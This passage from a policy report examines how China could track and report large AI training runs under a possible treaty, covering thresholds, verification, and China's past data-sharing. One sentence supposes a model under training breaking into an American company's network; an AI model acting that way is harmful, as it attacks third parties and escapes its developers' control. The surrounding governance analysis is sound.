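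The state could also fill most of the gaps in the records by asking developers directly. A developer has its own training logs wherever the machines are, so it can describe a cluster in Johor or a run across ten sites better than any platform could. The 2025 stocktake gave companies five days to answer. If the state questioned twenty developers every month with the same deadline, it would learn of a 100-day run while it was still under way, at almost no cost.

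But no known rule requires anyone to ask that question. Until somebody does, the state has only its existing records. Officials can demand more information, but they may not know when to do so or which companies to ask. In June 2026 Meituan, best known for food delivery, said it had trained a model on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Outlook Business. An official who wrote only to the famous AI laboratories could have missed it.

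Officials would also need a way to check the answers, and a company's accounts provide a crude one. Zhipu spent 1.59 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025. At 8 yuan per card-hour and 40 per cent utilisation, the whole sum would have bought at most 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP, with nothing left for salaries. The limit is loose, because cards that the company already owned could have cost less per hour, but an answer far above it would be hard to believe. Officials could also use meter readings and an inspection to check a cluster in China, but for one in Thailand they would depend on the developer's word or on help from a foreign operator.

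Some officials may prefer not to ask about restricted chips, because a written answer would give the government a record it might later have to explain. The security services may also know more than any ministry, but public documents don't show how much more. For instance, it is not publicly known whether anyone in Beijing had heard about Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand before Kratsios mentioned it.

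## Turning domestic records into an international report

No international agreement on large training runs is in force, so nobody knows exactly what China would have to report. But several groups of researchers have drafted agreements, and the information these drafts would require from governments is a reasonable standard for judging the Chinese records.

### What an agreement might require

One of the fullest drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and require international monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24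 FLOP. Before a monitored run, the government would report it to an international technical body, along with the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing.

A separate report would cover hardware. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would submit a register of all its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents and then update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and number of the cards, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. One H100-equivalent is 0.989 PFLOPS at FP16, so officials could easily convert Chinese capacity figures into this unit.

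The draft does not list the developer's name or the run's start and end dates as separate items, presumably because on-site inspectors would learn them anyway. A government that sent only a written report would have to include them.

Scher and colleagues also outline a gradual route to the full treaty. Early on, the United States and China would exchange confidential yearly disclosures about their most important AI systems. These would cover each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the locations and capacities of data centres. The two governments would also notify each other of training runs above an agreed size. Rival governments are much more likely to accept these measures than foreign inspectors who can veto a run.

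The proposals differ widely on which runs are large enough to matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which set thresholds: MIRI's draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre). The cluster sizes below are converted to PFLOPS.

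| Proposal | Runs needing monitoring or a licence | Banned runs | Clusters needing monitoring or a licence | Banned clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^22 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP | Above 16 PFLOPS | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not set | Above 10^25 FLOP | Not set | Not set |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 100 PFLOPS | Above 10,000 PFLOPS |
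| Aguirre | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP | Above 1,000 PFLOPS | Above 100,000 PFLOPS |

The reporting threshold largely determines how much work the report would take. At 40 per cent utilisation, China's AI capacity of September 2026 could complete in one day almost 9,000 training runs of 10^22 FLOP, but only nine of 10^25 FLOP.

A low threshold also leaves more room to dispute which rules apply to a run. One job in Shanghai's sample voucher claim comes to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP by one calculation and 1.4 × 10^21 by another. Under MIRI's draft, the job would need the inspectors' approval on the first calculation but would not have to be reported on the second. The existing register of computing centres includes only those with at least about 170 H100-class cards, so it would miss many of the clusters that MIRI's draft covers, though it would be adequate for Aguirre's proposal.

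To account for numerical precision, Scher and colleagues count operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher number, so training at 8 bits doesn't lower a developer's count.

A US executive order, issued in October 2023 and revoked in January 2025, included a reporting rule for cloud companies with clusters above 10^20 operations a second and fast connections between machines. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Huawei chips would fall below that threshold if its speed were measured at 16-bit precision, and above it at 8-bit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the order as evidence that governments can administer such reporting, but finds that neither the order nor the EU's AI Act set up an independent technical check on whether reports are accurate and complete.

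### What Chinese records could fill in

The table compares the likely contents of a report with the best Chinese record for each.

| Field | Best Chinese record | Level of detail | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Customer lists in Xiamen; model filings | Company name, with credit code in Xiamen | Customers behind resellers; developers that train on their own cards and file no model |
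| Site | MIIT's register; project and energy files | Individual centres | Which run took place where; sites abroad |
| Cards | April 2025 stocktake; Xiamen's daily report | Number of chips per centre; every card in Xiamen | An up-to-date national list by card model, with serial numbers |
| Connections between cards | None known | None | The whole field |
| Start and end | Shanghai voucher claims; operators' job logs | To the second in Shanghai | Runs without a voucher, unless officials demand the logs |
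| Total compute | None directly; estimates from voucher claims | Card-days, parameters and tokens | Precision and utilisation; runs without a voucher |
| Training data and code | Model filings; voucher claims | Description of the data; number of tokens | The code and the data themselves |
| Notice before the run | None known | None | The whole field |
| Purpose and capabilities | Model filings | Documents and test accounts | Models that developers keep in-house |

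China could fill in much of an annual disclosure like the one Scher and colleagues propose for the early stage. It has national records of its centres' locations and their capacity at a given date. For public models, the Cyberspace Administration also has the developers' filings.

A report on individual runs would be much harder to compile. The best records of developers, dates and compute come from two cities that collect them for their own purposes, and a run can be missing from both sets. Even when every field is recorded somewhere, the records don't share an identifier for the run, so an official would have to match a company in one file to a building in another and then guess which of the company's jobs produced the model listed in a third.

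The hardware register falls in between. In 2025 Shanghai's companies had five days to report their chips, so 120 days should be ample for a first national version. Updating it every 90 days would be new, since the stocktake was done only once. MIRI's draft also requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips between sites, which no known Chinese rule requires.

### A reporting duty for heavy users

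The smallest step China could take to close the gap is to require operators to report any user who occupies many cards for a long time. Operators know how many cards a user occupies and for how long, but not how many operations the user's program performed, so the reporting threshold has to be based on quantities they can count. Suppose the threshold is 2 million PFLOPS-hours by one user at one site within any 100 days, where a PFLOPS-hour is one hour's use of a card with a peak rate of 1 PFLOPS at FP16.

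This trigger suits a reporting threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the cards work twice as fast at 8 bits, the most that a user could compute before reaching it is:

2,000,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^15 ≈ 1.4 × 10^25 operations

A developer would need about 69 per cent utilisation to complete a 10^25 FLOP run at one site within 100 days without reaching the trigger, which would be exceptional for a large run. A 16-bit run of that size at 40 per cent utilisation would use 6.9 million PFLOPS-hours, more than three times the trigger.

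Reports would also arrive early enough to be useful. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 29,000 cards of 1 PFLOPS each would reach the trigger in just under three days, so officials would hear of it near the start. They would hear of a 10^25 FLOP run spread over the same period after 29 days. An agreement that required advance notice would need a separate duty on developers.

The form could have two short parts. The operator would give the user's credit code, the site, the model and number of cards, and the dates. The user would state whether the work was training, inference or something else. For training, the user would also give a name for the run, the precision, the expected total FLOP and any other sites involved. Users should send their part directly to the ministry, because a cloud company may be developing competing models. A reseller would have to pass the form on to its customer.

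MIIT's platform is the obvious channel, since every province already connects to it. Xiamen's centres already send most of the information that operators would have to supply, and they do so every day. The reporting duty would have to cover clusters that developers reserve for themselves, because the largest runs are most likely to happen there. It would also need a formal ministerial rule, because a policy opinion cannot establish fines. Operators would have to keep their job logs for a year or two so that someone could check the reports.

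The cost would be modest. If every card in China ran all the time, at most about 3,100 users could be above the trigger at once, and the actual number would be lower because large companies would each use enough cards for many such users. If all 3,100 reported monthly, and each report took one working day at a cost of 1,500 yuan, the whole industry would spend about 56 million yuan a year, a tenth of the rent for a single run of 10^26 FLOP. If only a tenth as many users reported, the ministry would receive about 15 reports per working day, which a small team could read.

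Firms would probably worry more about leaks than paperwork. The ministry would learn from the reports which companies were doing large training runs and roughly when those runs might finish. An official could leak this to a competitor or a foreign investor, so access to the reports would have to be tightly restricted.

Developers could still avoid the trigger by splitting a run across sites that are each just below the limit. A run of 10^26 FLOP, at 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, would need at least 35 such sites. Splitting it would probably be more trouble than reporting it honestly, at least for a company with nothing to hide.

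Machines abroad are a bigger gap, because MIIT can't impose duties on an operator in Malaysia. China would have to require its developers to report their runs abroad. MIRI's draft makes each government responsible for runs by any "entity within its jurisdiction", which is ambiguous when a Chinese company trains a model in Johor, Malaysia. China and Malaysia might both report the run, or each might leave it to the other.

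### Which authority could release the data

No known Chinese rule designates an authority to release data on training runs to another government. The State Council concludes treaties, and an agreement would probably require it to designate one office to handle the declarations. MIIT is a plausible choice because it would receive the new reports and already houses the office that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in China.

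MIIT could not simply send the other agencies' records along with its own. The NDA's annual survey is the hardest to use, because the Statistics Law restricts what officials may do with figures that identify a respondent. The Cyberspace Administration would have to agree to share anything from model filings. Some of the data, especially the locations of sensitive clusters, might also count as state secrets and would then need clearance under the secrecy law. The State Council or the Party leadership would therefore almost certainly decide whether to disclose the data regularly, and MIIT would carry out the decision.

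### Why a declaration still needs checking

A declaration is a government's own account of what happened in its territory. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide checking a declaration into two tasks. The foreign party has to confirm that the declared uses of computing power were what the government claims, and that there were no large undeclared uses. The second task is necessary because China could describe nine training runs accurately and leave out a tenth.

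The foreign party can reduce the work by first excluding machines that could not support a large run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes. In China this would exclude most of the 7,000 or more licensed centres and leave the 52 facilities with over 10,000 cards, plus those somewhat smaller. But if developers can train efficiently across many sites, the foreign party cannot exclude medium-sized centres.

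Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on computations in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. They think checks made without the other country's cooperation are of limited use for this, because a government can't reliably tell from outside what another country's machines are computing. It can still learn something about how many there are and where they are.

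### Counting chips and finding buildings

A foreign party could compare China's hardware register with manufacturers' records of chip sales to Chinese buyers. Any chips sold but not registered would need an explanation. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research organisation Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without tracing them to a company.

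Even a count that missed only 1 per cent of China's AI capacity could miss a large training run. In September 2026, 1 per cent is equivalent to about 26,000 cards of 1 PFLOPS, which could complete 10^26 FLOP in 111 days at 40 per cent utilisation. The actual uncertainty is much greater. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The growing number of Chinese-made chips adds to the uncertainty, because American officials can ask Nvidia for its sales records but have no such access to Huawei's. MIRI's draft would solve this by having chips monitored from the factory onwards, which the Chinese government would find hard to accept because it regards its chip industry as a matter of national security.

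Power data can reveal a site that the register omits. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW day and night. The grid company would notice such a load, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and chip factories also use a lot of electricity around the clock. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters to make sure none has become a secret data centre.

In most of China, the foreign party would also have to get the records from State Grid, which is state-owned. If the foreign party could install its own sealed meter at a declared centre, it could at least rule out a large training run there in a year when the centre used little electricity.

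Analysts can use satellite images without asking anyone for permission. They look mainly for cooling equipment, because a small building with a row of large cooling towers is unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten report on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. It found every facility above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better than a single public study.

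Satellites would probably find one 29,000-card centre, but perhaps not ten 4.4 MW centres sharing the same run. A government could also disguise a site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could put 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only at great expense, and that satellites would have a good chance of seeing the construction. Hiding a centre in an ordinary industrial building is easier, since lorries and workers attract no attention there. Satellite images of a known data centre also don't show what its cards are doing.

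Published models offer a further check on the declaration. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes matching every publicly available model to a verifiably reported training run. A capable Chinese model with no matching run would suggest that the declaration was incomplete or that the developer had trained abroad. China's list of filed services would help identify models to match, although many of the services are built on someone else's model. The check would miss an undeclared run if the developer kept the resulting model in-house.

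### Sampling and inspection

A foreign party can test a long declaration by checking a random sample of its entries. If 5 per cent of the entries are false, an inspector who checks 60 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. The odds are worse when a single site matters. If one of the 52 largest facilities has a false entry and inspectors visit 20 of them at random, they have a 62 per cent chance of missing it. No sample from China's register can include a centre that the register leaves out, so the foreign party should also choose some sites from its own sources, such as chip sales records or satellite images.

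It could also check a sample of a declared run. The developer would supply the code, the data and saved copies of the model from two points in training. The checkers would then repeat the steps between those points to see whether they got the same result, allowing for small numerical differences. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, repeating a thousandth of the work would take 1,000 cards rated at 1 PFLOPS each about three days at 40 per cent utilisation.

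No company would want to give a foreign government its code and data, so the repetition would have to happen on machines that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that the parties secure together, and Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre. Repeating the work there could show that the declared run was genuine. To find undeclared runs, the parties could use sealed power sensors to estimate the site's total computing and compare it with the declared jobs. If those jobs accounted for only 70 per cent of the total, the operator would have to explain the rest. Baker and colleagues warn that engineers have yet to build or properly test much of this technology.

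Inspectors can count cards, read serial numbers and question staff, so a visit is the most direct way to check a hardware register. Inspectors can learn less about past training, because an operator can delete logs much faster than it can remove 29,000 cards. Under MIRI's draft, a country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a formal call for an inspection, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. A country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

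Under the draft, a challenge inspection requires consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Blocking one would look suspicious, but would leave the other side without proof. Military sites would be especially difficult to inspect, although the draft allows less intrusive methods at sensitive facilities.

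Governments have long disliked inspections. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to them held up arms control during the Cold War, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence. The paper recommends limiting data-centre inspections to the largest clusters and protecting trade secrets. Nuclear inspectors now also leave instruments at the sites. Scher and colleagues cite International Atomic Energy Agency figures of over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals.

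People who work on a secret project may also reveal it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work among their six main ways of verifying an agreement, partly because none requires new technology. The value of these methods depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign government about an undeclared cluster would take an enormous personal risk, whatever protection the treaty promised.

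### A ledger under one government's control

China's oversight system would help it report internationally. The state can order companies to use one format, identify them by their credit codes and set short deadlines. It could also combine their answers into a confidential summary, so that foreign officials would not see individual customer lists. MIRI's draft gives a government five days to clarify another party's concern, and China has already carried out a national stocktake at that speed. A country that had never counted its computing centres would first have to build much of this system.

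The objection is that the government making the declaration would also control most of the evidence for it. To hide a centre with 29,000 cards, Beijing would have to remove the site from the records of MIIT and the NDA and make sure that State Grid did not disclose its electricity use. All three ultimately answer to the State Council. A foreign analyst who compared their records would find that they agreed, and might take this as confirmation of the declaration. In the United States, private cloud companies and utilities would hold more of the evidence, though the American government can keep facilities secret too.

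The disorder of the Chinese records currently offers some protection against a falsified report. MIIT and the NDA count different things, local governments keep their own files, and the totals don't always agree. An official who wanted to conceal a large site would have to find every record of it, and might well miss a voucher claim or an energy file in a district office. A single national ledger would make the report easier to prepare but also easier to falsify.

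Cryptography could help with part of this problem. Each evening, the platform could calculate a short code from that day's records and send only the code to the foreign party. The code would reveal nothing useful about the contents, but it would no longer match the records if anyone later changed them. Beijing could open a sample of old records for inspection, and the foreign party would know that nobody had rewritten them since. A record that was false when it was first entered would still match, so the foreign party would also need readings from instruments it had helped to install.

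## China's record and stated position on sharing such data

The Chinese government could compile a complete record of training runs and still decide not to share it with other countries. It has faced similar choices about data on nuclear material, supercomputers and coal, and has handled the three cases quite differently.

### Nuclear accounts

China keeps detailed domestic accounts of its nuclear material. Under State Council regulations of 1987, anyone who holds more than small amounts needs a licence and must measure the material, keep records and report to the authorities. For each accounting period, an operator works out:

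missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If the result is larger than measurement errors can explain, somebody has to look for the difference.

Some of this information goes to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept the agency's safeguards on all their nuclear material, but does not require this of China or the other four nuclear-weapon states it recognises.

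Under a voluntary offer agreement in force since 1989, China gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which ones to safeguard. For the chosen sites, China supplies design information and accounting reports, and inspectors visit to check them. China decides which facilities to list and can remove one later. The IAEA has selected only a handful, including a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi, so its yearly conclusion on China covers a small part of the country's nuclear material.

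China has also shared some data without inspections. In 1991 it promised to tell the IAEA about larger transfers of nuclear material to and from countries without nuclear weapons. Later that decade, China and eight other countries agreed to declare their stocks of civilian plutonium every year. China declared 40.9 kg of separated plutonium for the end of 2016, enough for about five bombs by the IAEA's rough figure of 8 kg per bomb.

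China then stopped making the declarations. It was starting to build fast reactors and reprocessing plants that could considerably increase the plutonium stock, and foreign analysts wondered whether some of the plutonium might go into warheads. Operators presumably still knew how much they had, but the government was no longer willing to publish the figure. Because the declarations were voluntary, no other country could insist on them.

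The nuclear case shows that Chinese agencies can run a precise accounting system, put the results in an international format and admit foreign inspectors to named sites. But an agreement on computing modelled on China's voluntary offer would let Beijing leave out the clusters that matter most. The exemption for nuclear-weapon states comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, however, and an agreement between China and the United States on training runs would presumably bind both equally.

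Computing is also harder to account for than plutonium. An inspector who arrives three months late can still weigh plutonium, but a finished training run leaves no stock of FLOP to measure. The formula would work for cards, since a centre's opening stock plus deliveries minus removals should equal the number in the racks. It could support a hardware register, but not a list of runs.

### The end of submissions to the Top500

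The Top500 list ranks the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year, and participation is voluntary. To enter, a machine's owner or manufacturer runs a standard test, which solves a large system of linear equations at 64-bit precision, and submits the speed.

Chinese machines held first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers from 2013 until 2018, and in 2019 China had more than 200 of the 500 entries. It then stopped submitting details of its most advanced systems. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, links this to rising geopolitical tension and American export controls, according to The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. China's fastest machine on the November 2025 list ran at less than 0.1 exaflops (10^17 operations a second), against about 1.8 exaflops for El Capitan in California.

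The export controls gave operators a good reason to be discreet. The United States put several Chinese supercomputing institutions on its export blacklist in 2015 and added more in 2019 and 2021. American officials could learn from a high ranking who had a fast machine and usually which processors were in it. But no Chinese order to stop submitting machines for ranking has become public, so the decision may have come from the government, the operators or both.

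Foreigners still learned something about the newer machines. In 2021, a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing, for simulating a quantum circuit on a new Sunway system, and its members described the machine's performance in their paper. Because scientists want credit for their work, they may publish such information even when the official channel has closed, but they do so irregularly and usually without a result on the standard test.

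Meanwhile, MIIT kept publishing national totals. The Star estimates that the 1,882 EFLOPS of AI capacity reported for March 2026 equals roughly 120 to 230 exaflops by the Top500's stricter standard. Differences in numerical precision therefore explain a factor of 8 to 16 in the 6,000-fold gap between the reported total and the Chinese entries on the list. The adjusted total is still about 400 to 700 times larger than those entries. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ordinary AI centres whose owners had no reason to run a test for scientific computers, so it is poor evidence of secret machines.

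This case is the closest to computing data, and it suggests that China may publish a national total while withholding data on individual machines. A report on training runs would be much more like a Top500 entry than like MIIT's total. But the case is weak evidence of how China would treat a binding duty to report, because submitting machines to the Top500 was voluntary. China also gave up little by leaving, since American laboratories continued to submit their machines and Chinese officials could read the list for free.

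### The coal that China had missed

In 2015, China's statisticians corrected their coal figures, raising the one for 2012 consumption by 17 per cent, from about 3.5 billion tonnes to 4.1 billion. The new figures drew on the 2013 economic census, which had found coal use by small companies and factories that the regular reports had missed.

In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (2012), Guan, Liu and colleagues calculated the country's 2010 carbon dioxide emissions from national energy statistics and again from provincial ones. The provincial total was 1.4 billion tonnes higher. They could find this discrepancy only because China published both sets of numbers. Public figures for computing power are too sparse for a similar comparison.

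Coal data also reach the United Nations, as part of the emissions inventories that countries submit under the climate convention. These have often been slow to arrive, and China submitted its inventory for 2012 in January 2017. At the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, China resisted foreign checks on its emissions, and the compromise provided for "international consultations and analysis" that respected national sovereignty. Foreign experts have since reviewed Chinese reports and asked officials questions. The 2015 Paris Agreement requires reports every two years, and the reviews must be non-intrusive and non-punitive.

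The correction is a point in China's favour. Chinese statisticians published it shortly before the Paris conference, without much publicity, even though it made the country's emissions look worse. The original error may not have been meant to mislead foreigners, since Chinese planners were relying on the same faulty numbers.

An error of that size would matter greatly for computing. If the real AI capacity in September 2026 was 17 per cent higher than the official 2,592 EFLOPS, the official figure would omit about 440 EFLOPS, enough for 15 simultaneous 100-day training runs of 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. A correction three years later would improve the historical record, but it would come long after the developers had finished their models.

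Energy statistics are also less sensitive. A national coal total doesn't identify any company, and nobody could have used the 2015 revision to sanction a power station's supplier. China's acceptance of climate reporting is therefore good evidence that it would exchange national totals of computing power, but much weaker evidence that it would name a developer and disclose where its cards are.

### Proposals for governing AI

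Chinese officials have made many proposals on international AI governance, but reporting training runs is not among the main ones. The 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for common standards for computing power, risk testing, management of AI according to type and level of risk, and the sharing of information about threats. Common standards could at least settle which numerical precision governments use to compare computing capacity. The plan sets no compute threshold and does not call on governments to report training runs or admit inspectors.

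On the same occasion, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The organisation was to encourage joint innovation, help poorer countries benefit from AI, and coordinate rules and standards. The proposal did not give it the task of receiving confidential reports, though a body with members and a secretariat could in principle do so, much as the IAEA does.

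China prefers multilateral forums. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI is not the preserve of major powers and should not slide into confrontation, according to 新京报's *全球人工智能竞赛进入“中美争霸”？外交部回应* (2026). She pointed to that year's World AI Conference and its high-level governance meeting as the place for cooperation. In November, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology. He also warned countries against stretching the concept of national security too far, the Egyptian news site Elbalad reported.

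His warning was presumably aimed at American export controls, but other governments could quote it back at China if it refused to share computing data on security grounds. They might also ask to see the data. A UN body would have to decide whether to show a report about a Chinese cluster to all its members or only to its own inspectors. Beijing is likely to be less willing to provide the details if more governments receive them.

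### The dialogue with Washington

China has nevertheless agreed to talk to the United States separately. The two governments held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and met again in America in September 2026. Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong described the second meeting as the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, 第一财经 reported on 24 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led that meeting, according to 聯合新聞網.

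The link with trade could help, for instance by letting the same officials exchange a concession on computing data for one on export controls. But it also puts the dialogue at risk whenever trade relations deteriorate. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of a separate dispute over American arms sales to Taiwan.

Trump and Xi announced the new AI dialogue after their Washington summit. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the next meeting was due by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), agree on most of the substance, including an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel to discuss incidents. The next exchange is "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The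 American text also calls the subject super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Beijing soon described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI (*China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

The most detailed Chinese description of the agenda for the November China-US AI talks is *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. A person involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 that there had been too little time for specifics in September, so the two governments planned to discuss them in November. The piece suggests that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. It also proposes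 making the talks part of a wider framework in which more countries have a say.

Bessent similarly expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

### What happened in November

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. They pledged more cooperation on it but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions, according to the same newspaper's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

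China's account of the agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI was vaguer than the American one. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi called for preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

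It is less clear whether the two delegations of officials held their own dialogue. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. On 24 November, the Chinese business outlet Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month, in a photo caption. Both reports are evidence that a meeting was planned, but neither government appears to have published an outcome. If the leaders' conversation counts as the promised exchange, then the exchange took place on time.

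None of these accounts of the agenda or the Shenzhen talks mentions compute thresholds or the reporting of training runs. Bessent mentioned computing power only to say that the United States was restricting China's access to it. The Caixin article, Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks closer to model development, but such a rule, like China's model filing, would miss models that developers keep in-house.

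The first information about a particular Chinese run may come through the incident channel. If a model under training in China broke into an American company's network, Beijing might have to explain who was training it and where, if only to show that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. American officials would learn nothing this way about runs that caused no incident.

Even this depends on rules that don't exist yet. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would answer on each side. The Commerce Ministry helps run China's side of the dialogue, but it manages none of the main records of computing centres. Whoever answers a call from Washington would need a quick way to reach MIIT, the NDA or the developer.

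### Chinese views on thresholds and inspectors

Compute thresholds are a familiar idea in China. In September 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published a non-binding AI safety governance framework, which recommends registering AI systems once their computing and reasoning capacity reaches an unspecified threshold. Earlier that year, a group of Chinese legal scholars drafted an AI law with extra duties for foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters or use.

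Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In March 2024, after a meeting in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined foreign colleagues in a statement calling on governments to register domestic training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. The aim was for each government to see the most advanced AI within its borders. Such registration would fill much of the gap in the Chinese records, but it would not by itself send any data abroad.

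Other experts would rather regulate what a system does than how much computing went into it. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that several prominent Chinese academics at a Hong Kong forum in December 2026 rejected American executives' calls to slow down AI. One was Gao Wen, who directs Pengcheng Laboratory, which hosts the NDA platform. He said that development came first and that restrictions should target systems able to exceed their design limits or change their own goals. An official can't tell from a computing centre's load whether a model has either ability.

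Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, proposed treating AI more like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. As DonanımHaber reports it, his proposal doesn't include notice before a training run, which would be roughly equivalent to the flight plans airlines file before take-off. The experts at the forum opposed a slowdown but were still open to working with the United States on safety risks, so their opposition doesn't imply that they oppose all reporting.

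China appears to have no explicit official position on foreign inspection of computing centres. It accepts IAEA inspectors at selected nuclear sites and international inspectors at declared chemical plants, so it has no blanket objection to foreigners checking industrial facilities. But those inspectors work for international organisations under long-established rules. Beijing would find it much harder to accept American officials inspecting a Huawei-equipped cluster, especially while the US government is trying to limit Huawei's technology. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' preview of the Shenzhen talks.

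Liu Yunjie's October 2026 article in the Party journal Qiushi suggests how Beijing might justify refusing to share such data. In Ginger River's translation, he calls computing power "a matter of national security" and argues that a shortage would hold back industry and even national defence. He also argues that China needs independent control of its computing network to protect its digital sovereignty. Liu is making a case for building the network and does not discuss international reporting, but an official who wanted to keep cluster data secret could use most of the same arguments.

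Liu also proposes extending the network abroad to support computing infrastructure in the Global South and in partner countries of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme. If China did this, its companies would operate machines on which foreign developers might train models. Beijing would then have to decide what to tell the host governments, and might come to prefer an agreed international format to separate demands from each government.

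### What Beijing could gain

The clearest benefit to China of sharing such data is getting American data in return. The Star cites estimates that the United States holds 50 to 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity. On those figures, the United States would declare at least as much capacity as China, and possibly more than three times as much. The United States publishes no national total for AI computing, because private companies own most of the infrastructure and measure it in different ways, so Chinese officials could learn a good deal from an honest American report.

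However, the United States would first have to collect the data. China has a national stocktake and several incomplete registers, whereas the United States has revoked the executive order that would have given it reports on large training runs. China could reasonably refuse to share details of its clusters until American agencies had comparable data to offer.

Reassuring the United States is a less certain benefit. If American officials fear that China is secretly training far larger models than it admits, an accurate report could calm them. But if the report showed that Chinese runs were small, they might conclude that the export controls were working and tighten them. China would benefit most from reassurance if the United States promised something in return, such as fewer restrictions on ordinary commercial chips.

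A country that takes part early can also influence the rules. Chinese negotiators would have strong views on whether to count 8-bit operations in full and how to treat several connected sites. They might favour a high threshold, because more American than Chinese companies can probably afford the largest runs. In the case of coal statistics, China accepted regular reviews after it had helped to write terms that protected its sovereignty.

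### What a report could expose

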